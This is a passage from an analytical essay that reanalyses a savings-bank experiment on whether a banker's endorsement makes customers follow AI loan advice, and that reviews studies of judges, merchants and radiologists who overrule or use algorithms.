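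Two of the other factors made a clear difference. Customers whose first decision agreed with the advice were 27 points more likely to end up following it. Older customers were less likely to follow it, by about 2 points for every ten years of age.

### Four loans, all with good advice

The 15.5-point effect of the banker comes almost entirely from the four loans on which both arms received the same advice, so it is doubtful that it also covers cases where the advice differed, as Yang and colleagues present it. Their regression includes all ten loans but gives every combination of a loan and a piece of advice its own baseline. On loan 8, for example, everyone in the AI-only arm read "invest" and everyone in the Human-AI arm read "don't invest", so neither combination has customers from both arms to compare. The same is true of all six loans on which the ratings differed. Those loans help to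 estimate the influence of things like age, but they add almost nothing to the estimate of the banker's effect.

The advice on those four loans correctly told customers to invest in two that were repaid and to avoid two that defaulted. People therefore followed good advice more often when a banker backed it, but this doesn't show whether a banker would have made them more or less sceptical of bad advice. Customers in both arms did receive the same wrong recommendation on loans 1 and 5, but with different risk ratings, so those loans don't allow a clean comparison. The experiment therefore neither supports nor refutes Green's worry that a human lends credibility to advice that doesn't deserve it.

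### How well the result holds up

The team repeated the regression in several ways.

| Analysis | Effect of the Human-AI arm on adherence (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Main regression | 15.5 | 4.6 |
| Allowing for differences between the two branches | 15.4 | 4.6 |
| Putting the straight-liners back in | 14.8 | 4.5 |
| Only the four loans with identical advice | 13.6 | 4.2 |

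A logistic regression, which suits yes-or-no outcomes better, also found a significant effect. So did an analysis of risk ratings, in which customers in the Human-AI arm ended up 0.27 steps closer to the rating they had received. These checks show that the result doesn't depend on one technical choice or on the seven excluded people. But they all use the same few dozen customers in each arm, so they can't show that other customers would behave the same way.

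An early report by the same four researchers in the newsletter efl insights (2022) gives more reason for caution. It used all 137 customers and a different regression. The effect of Human-AI advice on following the recommendation was positive but far from significant (0.179, standard error 0.234). The figures look like those of a logistic regression, in which case 0.179 amounts to about 4 percentage points. The corresponding figure in the later logistic regression is 0.984, more than five times as large.

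Leaving out the straight-liners can't explain much of this, since including them changed the later estimate by less than a point. A more likely reason is how the early analysis handled the six loans with different advice. It controlled for the loan and the advised risk rating separately, not for each combination of the two, so those six loans could influence the result. If customers found some of the bankers' recommendations harder to accept than the AI's, regardless of the source, that would have lowered the estimate.

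The later method is better for testing whether a banker's involvement makes the same advice more persuasive, because it compares people who read the same thing. The raw figures for the four loans point the same way. But a bank that brings in its bankers gets both the persuasion and the changed advice, so it needs to know how often customers follow whatever the bankers end up recommending. The evidence on that from these customers is much weaker than the 15.5 points suggest. The effect on risk ratings is steadier. efl insights reported that customers' final ratings were 0.25 steps closer to the advice in the Human-AI arm, almost the same as the 0.27 the team found three years later.

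## Did the bank's customers end up better off?

Yang and colleagues conclude that the banker's involvement made customers better off and more willing to follow the advice. In their regression, final payoffs were 44.92% higher in the Human-AI arm than in the AI-only arm. They call this "higher material welfare for consumers" in their *Management Science* abstract, and HEC Paris announced that these clients "achieved better financial returns".

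A payoff here is what a decision would have earned if the computer had drawn it for payment: 100 euros if the person kept the money, nothing if the borrower defaulted, and 100 euros plus compound interest if the loan was repaid. The result therefore measures how good people's choices were, not how much money most of them took home.

The regression is the one Yang and colleagues used for adherence, with the logarithm of the payoff as the outcome. The Human-AI arm scored 0.371 higher (standard error 0.139), which converts to 44.92%. Before the advice, payoffs in the two arms did not differ significantly. The team also split the decisions by the risk rating in the advice:

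| Decisions | Effect on adherence (percentage points) | Effect on log payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Riskier loans (rated 5 to 7) | 21.3 (standard error 6.0) | 0.791 (0.288) |
| Safer loans (rated 1 to 4) | 9.4 (6.2) | −0.014 (0.055) |

The banker therefore seems to have helped most where customers had most to lose. But the paper's appendix lists every loan, its outcome and the advice on it, which is enough to see where the gain comes from. The calculations below apply the paper's payoff formula to its list of loans and its published estimates, but do not appear in the paper.

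### Four loans on which following had to pay

Like the adherence estimate, the payoff estimate relies almost entirely on loans 2, 3, 6 and 7, where the advice was right. Investing in loans 2 and 3 earned 23 and 17 euros more than keeping the money, and staying out of loans 6 and 7 saved 100 euros on each. Following the advice on these loans more often therefore had to raise customers' payoffs.

The payoff result is therefore the adherence result converted into money, so it adds no independent evidence. Following the advice on these four loans instead of doing the opposite raises the payoff by an average of 2.40 on the paper's log scale. Multiplying that by the 15.5-point rise in adherence gives 0.372, and the published gain is 0.371. The match is closer than we should expect, since adherence need not have risen equally on every loan, but it leaves little of the payoff gain for anything else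 to explain.

The published estimate uses only the four loans on which the AI and the bankers gave identical advice. This is the cleanest way to test whether a banker's name persuades people, but a poor way to test whether customers gain from being persuaded, because it leaves out every loan that the AI or the bankers' majority got wrong. Each was wrong about three of the ten loans. On eight of the ten, both made the same recommendation, though their risk ratings sometimes differed. Two of those eight recommendations were wrong: staying out of loan 1 gave up 131 euros, and investing in loan 5 lost 100. Across all eight, following the recommendation was worth about 9 euros more per loan than doing the opposite, compared with 60 euros across the four. If the banker had raised adherence by 15.5 points on all eight, customers would have gained about 1.40 euros per loan instead of about 9.

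Adherence to the mistaken recommendations may not have risen that much, but a claim about welfare needs to include those recommendations because customers can't filter out bad advice when they invest.

### Riskier loans, or warnings?

The split by risk has a similar problem. Among the riskier loans, only loans 6 and 7 carried the same advice in both arms, which was not to invest. Among the safer loans, only loans 2 and 3 did, and the advice was to invest.

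The experiment can't separate the effect of risk from the effect of being told to avoid a loan. Customers may rely on a banker more when a loan makes them nervous, which is how Yang and colleagues interpret the result. They may also pay more attention to a banker's warning than to her encouragement, perhaps because encouragement sounds like selling. Both explanations predict a larger effect on loans 6 and 7.

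It is also odd that Yang and colleagues use a high risk rating to measure uncertainty. Loan 6 had an estimated default risk of 80% to 90%, and loan 2's was 10% to 20%. If those estimates were right, the two loans' outcomes would be about equally easy to guess. The team acknowledges that risk and uncertainty are different concepts. It reports consistent results when it uses customers' own initial risk ratings instead, but doesn't publish those results. That analysis could be more informative, because the same loan would count as risky for one customer and safe for another.

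It isn't clear that adherence rose more on the riskier loans. The two estimates differ by 11.9 points, but each is imprecise. If they were independent, the difference would have a standard error of about 8.6 points and a p-value of about 0.17. This is only a rough check, because both estimates come from the same customers, but the paper doesn't report a better one.

The contrast in payoffs looks much stronger than the contrast in adherence, mainly because more money was at stake on loans 6 and 7. Ignoring the advice meant losing everything on loan 6 but missing out on only 17 euros on loan 3. Even if adherence had risen equally on all four loans, about 96% of the gain on the log scale would have come from loans 6 and 7.

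The published gain involves few decisions. The rates in the appendix imply that customers initially invested in loans 6 and 7 in 30 of 90 decisions in the AI-only arm and 30 of 84 in the Human-AI arm. An effect of 0.791 on those loans would result if customers kept the 100 euros instead of losing it in about 17 more of every 100 decisions, or roughly 14 of the Human-AI arm's 84.

### A percentage that changes with the unit

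Economists often take the logarithm of an outcome because small differences in logs are close to percentage changes. Yang and colleagues used logs because the payoffs were skewed by a few large ones. Zero has no logarithm, so they first added one euro to every payoff. This method gives enormous weight to the zeros. Going from 100 euros to 200 counts as 0.7, while going from zero to 100 counts as 4.6. If they had measured payoffs in cents and added one cent, going from zero to 100 euros would have counted as 9.2.

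Chen and Roth (2022), in *Logs with zeros?*, prove that this is a general problem. If a treatment changes the share of people whose outcome is zero, a researcher can get an effect of any size by choosing a suitable unit. This is because a rise from zero to a positive number isn't any particular percentage, so how much it counts depends on the unit. They also show that multiplying the outcome by a large number changes the estimate by approximately the treatment's effect on the share of non-zero outcomes times the logarithm of that number.

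They tested how much this matters by repeating the analyses in ten papers from the *American Economic Review* that used a similar transformation. Multiplying the outcome by 100, as when converting dollars to cents, changed the estimated effect by more than 100% in five of the ten. In the papers whose estimates barely changed, the treatment had little or no effect on the share of zeros.

Most of the estimated effect in the savings-bank experiment comes from a change in how many payoffs were zero. If adherence rose by 15.5 points on each of the four loans, the share of non-zero payoffs rose by about half that, since only loans 6 and 7 could leave a customer who ignored the advice with nothing. By Chen and Roth's rule, measuring payoffs in cents would then raise the estimate from 0.371 to about 0.73 and the reported gain to 107%. Measuring them in units of 100 euros would lower the reported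 gain to about 6%, even though the customers' decisions would be the same in each case.

The published 45% can't be a rise in average euros. A customer who made the best choice on all four loans would have averaged 110 euros. In the AI-only arm, 123 of 180 final decisions matched the advice, so the average was at least 78 euros, even if all the other decisions departed from the advice in the most expensive way. A 45% rise from there would bring the average to almost 114 euros, above the 110-euro maximum.

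The log gives extreme weight to losing everything, given a stake of 100 euros. Someone who valued payoffs this way would turn down a bet with an 85% chance of doubling the 100 euros and a 15% chance of losing it. Chen and Roth accept that researchers may want to give extra weight to low outcomes, but advise them to choose that weight openly.

To express an effect as a percentage, Chen and Roth suggest dividing the average effect in ordinary units by the control group's average. On the four loans, following the advice was worth 60 euros more than doing the opposite. The 13.6-point rise in adherence that the team found on those loans alone therefore implies a gain of about 8 euros per 100 staked, and the 15.5-point estimate implies about 9. Using the separate estimates for riskier and safer loans gives just under 12. AI-only customers probably averaged about 90 euros on these loans, so the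 gain is somewhere near 10%. This figure is uncertain, since the confidence interval around the 13.6 points alone runs from about 3 to 13 euros.

A gain of eight or twelve euros on a 100-euro stake is still worthwhile, but it applies only to four loans on which the advice was right.

### All ten loans, in euros

The table shows how much each loan paid per 100 euros under the experiment's rules and how much a customer would have ended up with by following each source's advice exactly.

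| Loan | Investing | Following the AI | Following the Human-AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 231.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 2 | 123.4 | 123.4 | 123.4 |
| 3 | 116.8 | 116.8 | 116.8 |
| 4 | 136.7 | 136.7 | 136.7 |
| 5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 6 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 7 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 8 | 172.8 | 172.8 | 100.0 |
| 9 | 209.9 | 100.0 | 209.9 |
| 10 | 124.9 | 124.9 | 124.9 |
| Average | 111.6 | 107.5 | 111.2 |

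A customer who ignored all advice and invested in every loan would have done slightly better than one who followed the bankers, and about 4 euros per loan better than one who followed the AI. The AI's costly mistakes included advising against loans 1 and 9, which paid more than any others.

The customers did better still on their own. Yang and colleagues report that, across all three arms, the decisions people made before receiving advice would have paid 115.2 euros on average, compared with 110.8 for their decisions afterwards. The experiment had no group that decided twice without advice, so we can't tell whether the advice caused the fall. But one would expect a fall when people move towards advice that pays less than their own first choices.

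These averages give a rough estimate of V, the value of the advice. For someone who followed every recommendation, it was about −7.7 euros per loan with the AI's advice and −4.0 with the bankers'. Both values are negative, so any benefit from the banker probably came from her giving better advice rather than from persuading customers to follow it. If she raised adherence by 15.5 percentage points on good and bad recommendations alike, her persuasion cost customers about 1.20 euros per loan. Her advice was also worth 3.7 euros more per loan than the AI's, a gain of about 2.60 euros if customers followed it in 70% of decisions. On these assumptions, having her involved left customers about 1.40 euros per loan better off.

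This explanation is nearly the opposite of the published one, and neither is reliable. The whole 3.7 euros comes from loans 8 and 9, and the loan the bankers got right happened to pay more.

### How much ten loans can show

Ten loans are too few to show that the advice was bad, because the outcome of one loan can reverse the comparison. The AI estimated an 80% to 90% chance that the borrower on loan 1 would default, but the borrower repaid. If the borrower had defaulted, investing in everything would have paid only 88 euros per loan, while the returns from following either set of advice would not have changed. Assuming half of the customers chose loan 1 in their first decisions, their average would have dropped from 115.2 to about 104 euros, and following either set of advice would have been an improvement.

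The experiment's payoff rule also favoured the high-interest loans that both sources tended to reject. It treated each investment as growing at compound interest until the end of the term, whereas the borrowers owed monthly instalments. On loan 1, those instalments add up to about 153 euros for every 100 lent, compared with 231 under the rule. If lenders simply collected the instalments, and still lost their whole investment when a borrower defaulted, investing in all ten loans would have returned 88 euros per loan. Following the AI would have returned 98, and following the Human-AI advice almost 100. Customers were right to go by the rule they were given, but it makes rash lending look better than it would be at a real bank.

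Payoffs also varied less after the advice, which counts in its favour. Their standard deviation fell from 54.1 euros to 47.6, and cautious people may accept a lower average in return for less risk. Whether that trade was worthwhile depends on how much the 100 euros mattered to them. With the same deduction for risk, the narrower spread would be worth about 8 euros to the investor from *Money Doctors* with an anxiety level of 2.5 if the 100 euros were all she had. That is more than the 4.3 euros by which the average fell. If she had 10,000 euros in savings, it would be worth about 8 cents. The comparison is approximate because the standard deviation includes differences between customers and between loans as well as the risk that any one person faced.

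These points make it hard to say that the advice harmed customers, but they don't show that the banker's involvement left them better off. If ten loans are too few to show that advice that is right seven times in ten loses money, then four loans on which the advice was always right are too few to show that more persuasive advice makes money. The experiment does support the conclusion that customers followed sound advice more often when a banker was involved, and that following it would have earned them more on those loans.

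Yang and colleagues make the welfare claim more carefully than the press release does. They limit it to their own setting and warn against extending it to cases where the AI's predictions are unreliable, because consumers there might trust the joint advice too much. That warning is right, but it should also cover reliable systems. This AI was typical of its field and still made mistakes on three in ten loans, and a customer who acts on one of those mistakes is not helped by the system's average accuracy.

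The study's data files, which the journal hosts, could settle some of this without another experiment. The most useful figure would be the average payoff in euros in each arm, over all ten loans, before and after the advice. It would reflect the bankers' changes to the advice, customers' response to it and everyone's mistakes, but it would still cover only ten loans. A firmer answer would need many more loans, with enough wrong recommendations given in identical form under both labels to see whether a banker's name makes wrong advice more persuasive too. The experiment in the Behavioural Insights Team's *Artificial Intelligence and Retail Investing* (2024) took a step in that direction by attributing both sound and unsound suggestions to a human, an AI or a human using an AI.

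## Does the human make the advice more accurate?

The savings bank's bankers departed from the AI's advice on about three loans in ten and may have made it slightly less accurate, but the experiment was too small to tell. Other researchers, often with much more data, have studied bail judges, retail merchants and radiologists who could overrule an algorithm. Some found that the human improved accuracy, and others found that the human reduced it. Most of these studies measure the professional's own decision, which no consumer has to accept, so they show whether a human improves the advice but not whether anyone would follow it.

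A reviewer who is good at spotting an AI's mistakes can still make its advice less accurate. Suppose an AI is right in 70 cases out of 100. A reviewer corrects 40% of its 30 mistakes, which is 12, but spoils 20% of its 70 correct answers, which is 14. The advice is now right in 68 cases. She is twice as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one, so she clearly has some ability to tell them apart, but accuracy still falls because the AI has more than twice as many right answers as wrong ones.

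The same reviewer would improve on a weaker AI. If it were right about only 50 cases, she would correct 20 mistakes and spoil 10 correct answers, raising the total to 60. If it were right about 90, she would correct 4 and spoil 18, and the total would fall to 76. At these rates, she raises accuracy when the AI is right less than two-thirds of the time and lowers it when the AI is right more often. A sensible reviewer would overrule the AI less often once she learned how accurate it was.

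### Better than the human, or better than the AI?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, found a similar pattern when they pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments measured how well people alone, an AI alone, and the two together did a task. In over 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

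On average, people did 0.64 standard deviations better with the AI's help than without it. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread, and using it as the unit lets researchers pool experiments that scored different things.) But people and AI together did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone in the same experiment.

Whether doctors using an AI count as more or less accurate can depend on the benchmark. If doctors alone are right about 60% of the time, an AI alone about 80%, and doctors using the AI about 75%, then doctors using the AI are 15 points more accurate than doctors alone but 5 points less accurate than the AI alone. A clinic needs the first figure to decide whether to buy the AI for its doctors, but it needs the second to decide whether doctors should check an AI that could work alone, and many studies don't report the second.

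The better of the two is a demanding benchmark. When the human and the AI are about equally good, the higher score will be partly luck, which makes the combination look slightly worse than it is. A bank that already has an AI and is deciding whether to add a banker should instead always compare the combination with the AI alone.

The pooled results suggest that adding a human tends to improve performance, compared with using the AI alone, when people are better than the AI, and to worsen it when the AI is better. Where people were better, the combination beat them by 0.46 standard deviations, so it beat the AI by even more. Where the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54 standard deviations.

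One research team's experiments show the contrast well because they kept the AI's accuracy, the screen and the pool of participants the same and changed the task. The AI was right 73% of the time. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. At identifying birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves.

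Results varied greatly between experiments, so these averages are a poor guide to any particular bank or clinic. Some participants were doctors, but others were students or people who do small paid tasks online, and most researchers invented their own tasks. Professionals who do the same job every day might do better.

### Judges and merchants at work

Most bail judges in one American city made worse decisions by overriding an algorithm. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020. For each defendant, the judge saw a recommendation to release or detain, based on a simple points system that used facts such as age and prior arrests. The system predicted misconduct about as well as more sophisticated machine learning did. Judges could override the recommendation for any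 reason, and did so in 12% of cases where it was to release and 54% where it was to detain.

This observational study did not randomize which judges could override the algorithm, but the court's rota assigned judges to cases more or less at random, so they saw similar defendants. Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with how the algorithm would have done if it had released the same share of defendants, since lenient judges would otherwise look worse simply because they released more people. The judges' discretion raised the share of released defendants who missed a court date or were arrested again by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. The figure for the algorithm alone is an estimate, because nobody can observe what jailed defendants would have done if released.

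About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% chose their overrides no better than chance. The average therefore doesn't show that a minority of judges made decisions more accurate.

These judges had little chance to learn about the person in front of them. They usually decided before the hearing, based on a written report. The hearing rarely lasted five minutes, and they seldom asked the defendant anything. The report did include some information that the algorithm didn't use, such as a detailed description of the charges or a court officer's note that the defendant showed signs of mental illness. But a banker who has known a client for ten years may have much more to add than these judges had.

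Two field experiments with retail merchants, who usually know their products well, reached opposite results. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) studied a seller of car parts whose merchants could override a data-driven decision tool. The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) studied a spare-parts chain whose merchants could adjust the demand forecasts used by an inventory algorithm. Their adjustments raised profitability by 4.92% compared with the algorithm alone.

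The results may differ because of when the merchants stepped in. In the first experiment they overruled the tool, while in the second they corrected one of its inputs and left the rest to the algorithm. If that is the reason, a bank might do better to let its bankers correct the facts about a borrower than to let them rewrite the recommendation. But the experiments may have differed in other ways that mattered, so testing this explanation would require a trial of both approaches in one company.

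In both experiments, merchants were most useful for products whose sales were still growing. In the first, their overrides raised profits for these products and lowered them for mature and declining ones. In the second, merchants cut the average squared error of the forecasts for growing products from 5.98 to 2.35 but barely changed it for established ones (2.26 to 2.25), according to the web appendix by Kesavan and colleagues. An algorithm has little sales history to learn from when a product is new, so a merchant who has talked to customers or suppliers may have more information. But only 521 of the 17,476 products were in the growing group.

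When Kesavan and colleagues ranked the products by how much money they had made the year before, the top fifth accounted for 97% of the net profit gain from adjusting forecasts. Adjustments lowered profits in two of the lower tenths and perhaps in one more. Among established products, merchants changed the forecast for 82% of the more profitable half and 79% of the less profitable half, so they stepped in almost as often where adjusting brought little or no gain. They may have taken more care when more money was at stake.

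Observational evidence on forecasting is also mixed. *Forecast value added in demand planning*, by Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, combined about 147,000 forecasts from six earlier studies and found that human adjustments typically improved accuracy for just over half of products. Raising a forecast was more likely to make it worse, while lowering it usually helped, especially when the change was large. People may raise forecasts partly because they hope to sell more. If advisers have a similar bias, a bank could trust them more when they warn against an AI's recommendation than when they are enthusiastic about it.

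### Counting the same evidence twice

Even experts with useful knowledge can combine it badly with an AI's advice. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 227 professional radiologists who read chest X-rays from past patients. Each radiologist worked under four conditions, in random order: the X-ray alone, with the AI's estimated probabilities of disease, with the patient's clinical history, and with both. The AI was an image classifier first described in 2019 and trained on about 250,000 X-rays. It had no access to the clinical history.

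The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average, even though their estimates moved towards the AI's. Their diagnoses got better when the AI was very confident and worse when it was uncertain. Seeing the clinical history did improve their diagnoses, which shows that they could make good use of information the AI didn't have.

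Accuracy here means agreement with the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, because no definitive test exists for most of these conditions. If an AI correctly found something that all five had missed, the finding would count as an error. Agarwal and colleagues report similar results when they construct the standard in other ways, but no such standard can establish for certain who was ill.

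They trace the radiologists' trouble to two mistakes. One was giving the AI's prediction too little weight, which is the opposite of the automation bias in the mammogram experiment that the EDPS cites. On its own, this mistake would only have wasted some of the AI's value, because someone who moves part of the way towards good advice still ends up better informed.

The other mistake, treating the AI's opinion as independent of their own, can do harm. Suppose a radiologist initially thinks a patient has a 50% chance of pneumonia, and the X-ray raises her estimate to 75%. The AI's estimate from the same X-ray is also 75%. If it is based only on what she saw, it gives her no new information, and she should stay at 75%. But if she treats it as based on different evidence, she will triple the odds a second time, from three to one to nine to one, and raise her estimate to 90%. She may then order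 a treatment that a 75% chance would not have justified.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models how this mistake affects decisions as AI improves. In the model, the effect depends on the overlap, the share of the AI's information that the human already has. If the overlap is small, even a weak AI's advice helps her. If it is moderate, a weak AI makes her decisions worse because double-counting harms them more than the new information helps, and the advice improves her decisions only once the AI is good enough. If the overlap is large, the best decisions always come from either the human or the AI deciding alone.

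In theory, AI alone eventually does best in all three cases if it keeps improving and people keep double-counting. Training people to combine the evidence better would delay that point. But the result counts against the kind of review that the savings bank tested, where the bankers and the AI had the same facts about each loan, so their information overlapped almost completely. Bankers who knew the borrowers might well have done better.

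The main studies of professionals compare as follows.

| Study | Setting and AI | Design | Was there an AI-only benchmark? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angelova and colleagues | Bail decisions, 2016–2020; points-based risk score | Observational, with near-random assignment of judges | Yes, an estimated one | Misconduct 2.4 points higher with judges' discretion |
| Kesavan and Kushwaha | Car-parts retailer, published 2020; data-driven decision tool | Field experiment | Yes | Profitability 5.77% lower with overrides |
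| Kesavan and colleagues | Spare-parts chain, published 2025; demand forecasts for an inventory algorithm | Field experiment that divided products between two arms | Yes | Profitability 4.92% higher with adjustments |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Chest X-rays; image classifier from 2019 | Experiment on past cases, with information shown in random order | Yes | No average gain from showing radiologists the AI, which beat 78% of them |

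### What a reviewer has to add

A reviewer can improve on a good AI only if she has private information, meaning relevant facts or experience that the AI lacks. She also introduces errors when she checks the AI's work, so her knowledge has to improve the advice more than those errors worsen it.

Kesavan and colleagues put this into a formula. Let ε be the algorithm's error, the gap between its forecast and actual demand, and let η be the merchant's adjustment. The variance of the error that remains after the adjustment is

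var(ε + η) = var(ε) + var(η) + 2 × cov(ε, η)

Here var(η) is the variation that the adjustments add. The covariance, cov(ε, η), is negative when the merchant tends to raise forecasts that are too low and lower those that are too high. The total falls only if cov(ε, η) is below −½ × var(η).

The merchants at the spare-parts chain met this condition comfortably. Their adjustments added 2,361 units of variance, but the covariance was −2,065, so they also removed twice that amount, or 4,130 units, of error. The net improvement was about 1,768 units. If the merchants had known half as much, so that the covariance was about −1,032, they would have removed only 2,065 units, less than they added, and the forecasts would have become less accurate.

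The formula also shows why small corrections are safer than large ones. If a reviewer's adjustments are typically as large as the algorithm's errors, they help only if their correlation with those errors is more negative than −0.5. If her adjustments are half as large, the correlation only has to be more negative than −0.25. A banker who can only accept or reject a loan cannot make a small correction, so she needs to be fairly sure she is right before she overrides the algorithm.

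Reviewers are therefore more useful when they make different mistakes from the AI. If a merchant forecasts demand from the same past sales as the algorithm, her forecast will tend to be too high when the algorithm's is too high, so it won't help her see which way to correct the algorithm. This is true even if she is as accurate as the algorithm. A less accurate merchant who regularly visits garages might improve the forecasts more.

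Useful private information often takes effort to get, and an AI's advice can discourage people from getting it. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, model a doctor who sees the advice before deciding how much to investigate. The treatment in their example greatly helps patients with severe illness, slightly helps those with mild illness, and harms a third group. Without the AI, the doctor chooses to investigate which kind of patient she has. The AI's advice can make her confident enough not to, even though investigating would have led to better decisions on average.

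The doctor in this model weighs the benefit of further tests against the effort they take, so she isn't careless, but the effort she saves leaves her patients with worse decisions. Chen and colleagues prove that this can't happen when there are only two possibilities, such as a borrower who will either repay or default. Their result assumes that the decision-maker reasons correctly, so it doesn't rule out the mistakes that radiologists made. It does suggest that reviewers are more likely to be misled into stopping early when they face several quite different possibilities, as doctors often do.

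Private information is of little use to a reviewer who can't tell when it matters. In Angelova and colleagues' study, the good and bad judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They seem to have differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. When asked what mattered in setting monetary bail, the better judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the worse ones put more on demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had committed a serious violent offence while on release.

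A court or bank therefore can't identify good reviewers by counting how often they override. It would have to compare the results, which may take more data than it has. The average judge in the study had about 610 cases, but Angelova and colleagues warn that their estimates are generally too imprecise to show reliably how well any individual judge did. They estimated that about 10% of judges beat the algorithm but couldn't reliably identify which ones. Better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement, but were otherwise similar to the other judges in experience, politics and demographics.

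Reviewers may also get better or worse with practice. A banker might learn which loans the AI tends to misjudge, or she might check it carefully for a week and then start approving everything. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithms that assist people and found that only 51 dealt with such changes. A trial that shows an algorithm's advice for some cases and hides it for others can give misleading results, because what people learn from the cases with advice may affect their decisions in the cases without it.

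In one such trial, in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge saw an algorithm's assessment of randomly selected defendants before making pretrial decisions. Imai and colleagues found no evidence that seeing the assessment in one case affected decisions in later cases, but acknowledged that their test may have been too weak to detect an effect. The savings bank's bankers assessed only ten loans each, probably too few to form a habit.

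### Studies with generative AI

The professionals in all these studies worked with older kinds of AI that predicted a risk or a quantity. Published experiments don't yet show that people work more successfully with generative AI, which includes the language models behind chatbots, though its ability to explain its reasons and answer questions might help. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, updated their earlier work with 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which had been in the first analysis. People again did better with AI than without it, by 0.53 standard deviations, but the combination again did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations.

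Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons in the update measured the AI alone, so more than nine-tenths of this evidence can't show whether the human added anything. Those 171 may also be unusual, since researchers might be more likely to test an AI alone on tasks it does well. The update includes only peer-reviewed work, which takes time to publish, so many of the systems in it are probably weaker than those now in use. A stronger AI would leave reviewers even less room to improve the advice, by the arithmetic at the start of this section, unless it also gave them better reasons for deciding when to trust it.

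For the update, AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage themselves and had a different AI check a larger sample, but they acknowledge that models from different companies may make similar errors. It is somewhat reassuring that the update agrees with the earlier analysis, which people carried out in the usual way.

In a fact-checking experiment reported in *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025), 233 participants checked claims with an AI's help and were right 66% of the time on average, compared with 70% for the AI alone. The experiment used only ten tasks, so the four-point gap is imprecise, but it is close to the two-point loss that the imaginary reviewer caused with an AI of the same accuracy.

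The newer evidence is more encouraging about dividing the work. Human-AI combinations performed better when the human and the AI handled different parts of a task, whether compared with people alone or with the better of the human and the AI. In the earlier analysis, only three experiments had assigned the parts in advance, and their average gain was too uncertain to support a conclusion. The new result is a correlation across studies, so researchers may have chosen to divide tasks where collaboration already works well. But it fits the finding from the spare-parts chain, where merchants supplied a forecast and left the rest to the algorithm.

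### Sharing out the cases

Another way to divide the work is to assign each case to either the human or the AI. Agarwal and colleagues used their results to work out the best arrangement for chest X-rays, accounting for the cost of radiologists' time. Under that arrangement, most cases go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction. Few go to a radiologist with the AI's help, though many more would if radiologists correctly combined the AI's prediction with their own assessment.

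This refines the common proposal, also made in the In-Mind article, that the AI should pass its doubtful cases to a person. Radiologists made worse diagnoses when they saw the predictions of an unsure AI. If other professionals react the same way, a bank that sends its bankers the difficult loans should hide the AI's rating at least until they have formed their own view. The savings bank did roughly this by asking for a first assessment without the AI, but the advice customers received came from the second assessment.

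A serious weakness of sharing out cases by the AI's confidence is that nobody checks the cases where the AI is confident and wrong. If the model confidently rated a loan as safe, a banker who had read that the borrower's employer was closing would never see the case, even though she could help with it. A bank could also send her a random sample of the confident cases, or let her flag events that the model can't know about, but either would take up some of the time the arrangement was meant to save.

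## Do people follow AI advice more when a human stands behind it, and why?

A banker who doesn't make an AI's advice more accurate can still help customers by getting them to act on it. On the four loans where the AI and the bankers gave identical, correct advice, the savings bank's customers followed it about 14 percentage points more often when they thought a banker had the final say. Whether a banker's involvement would also lead them to follow bad advice more often depends on why it influences them. If they thought a banker would make the advice more accurate, her involvement should stop influencing them once they learn that she doesn't. If her involvement simply put them at ease, they might follow any advice she approves, even if it is bad.

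### Two routes to persuasion

Petty and Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model (1986) separates these reasons. People can judge a message by its content (the central route), by cues such as who is speaking (the peripheral route), or by both at once.

On the central route, customers might expect a banker to understand a loan's context better than an AI does, or to add bias. On the peripheral route, Yang and colleagues point to reassurance, shared responsibility, and social pressure to go along with a person.

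If customers use the central route, two advisers should persuade them more than one, and telling them that the AI and the banker are equally accurate should remove most of the banker's advantage. If they use the peripheral route, the banker's advantage should survive that information and be largest among people who feel unsure. It should also be about as large for bad advice as for good, because the comfort a banker provides doesn't depend on what the advice says.

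In practice, it is hard to tell whether customers are responding to who gives the advice or to how good they think it is. A customer who can't assess a loan herself may reasonably take the banker's experience as evidence that the advice is sound.

### A banker with and without an AI

Customers in the Human-only arm read the same advice as those in the Human-AI arm, but with no mention of the AI. Comparing the two arms tests whether two advisers persuaded people more than one. If customers followed the Human-AI advice because they thought a banker and an AI would catch each other's mistakes, those in the Human-only arm should have followed it less.

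Adherence was 5.4 percentage points lower in the Human-AI arm than in the Human-only arm, with a standard error of 3.7. The difference is not statistically significant, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 13 points lower to 2 points higher. Mentioning the AI therefore probably didn't make the banker more persuasive, and it may have made her less so. This comparison is more complete than the one between the Human-AI and AI-only arms, because both groups received identical advice on all ten loans, including the three that the bankers got wrong.

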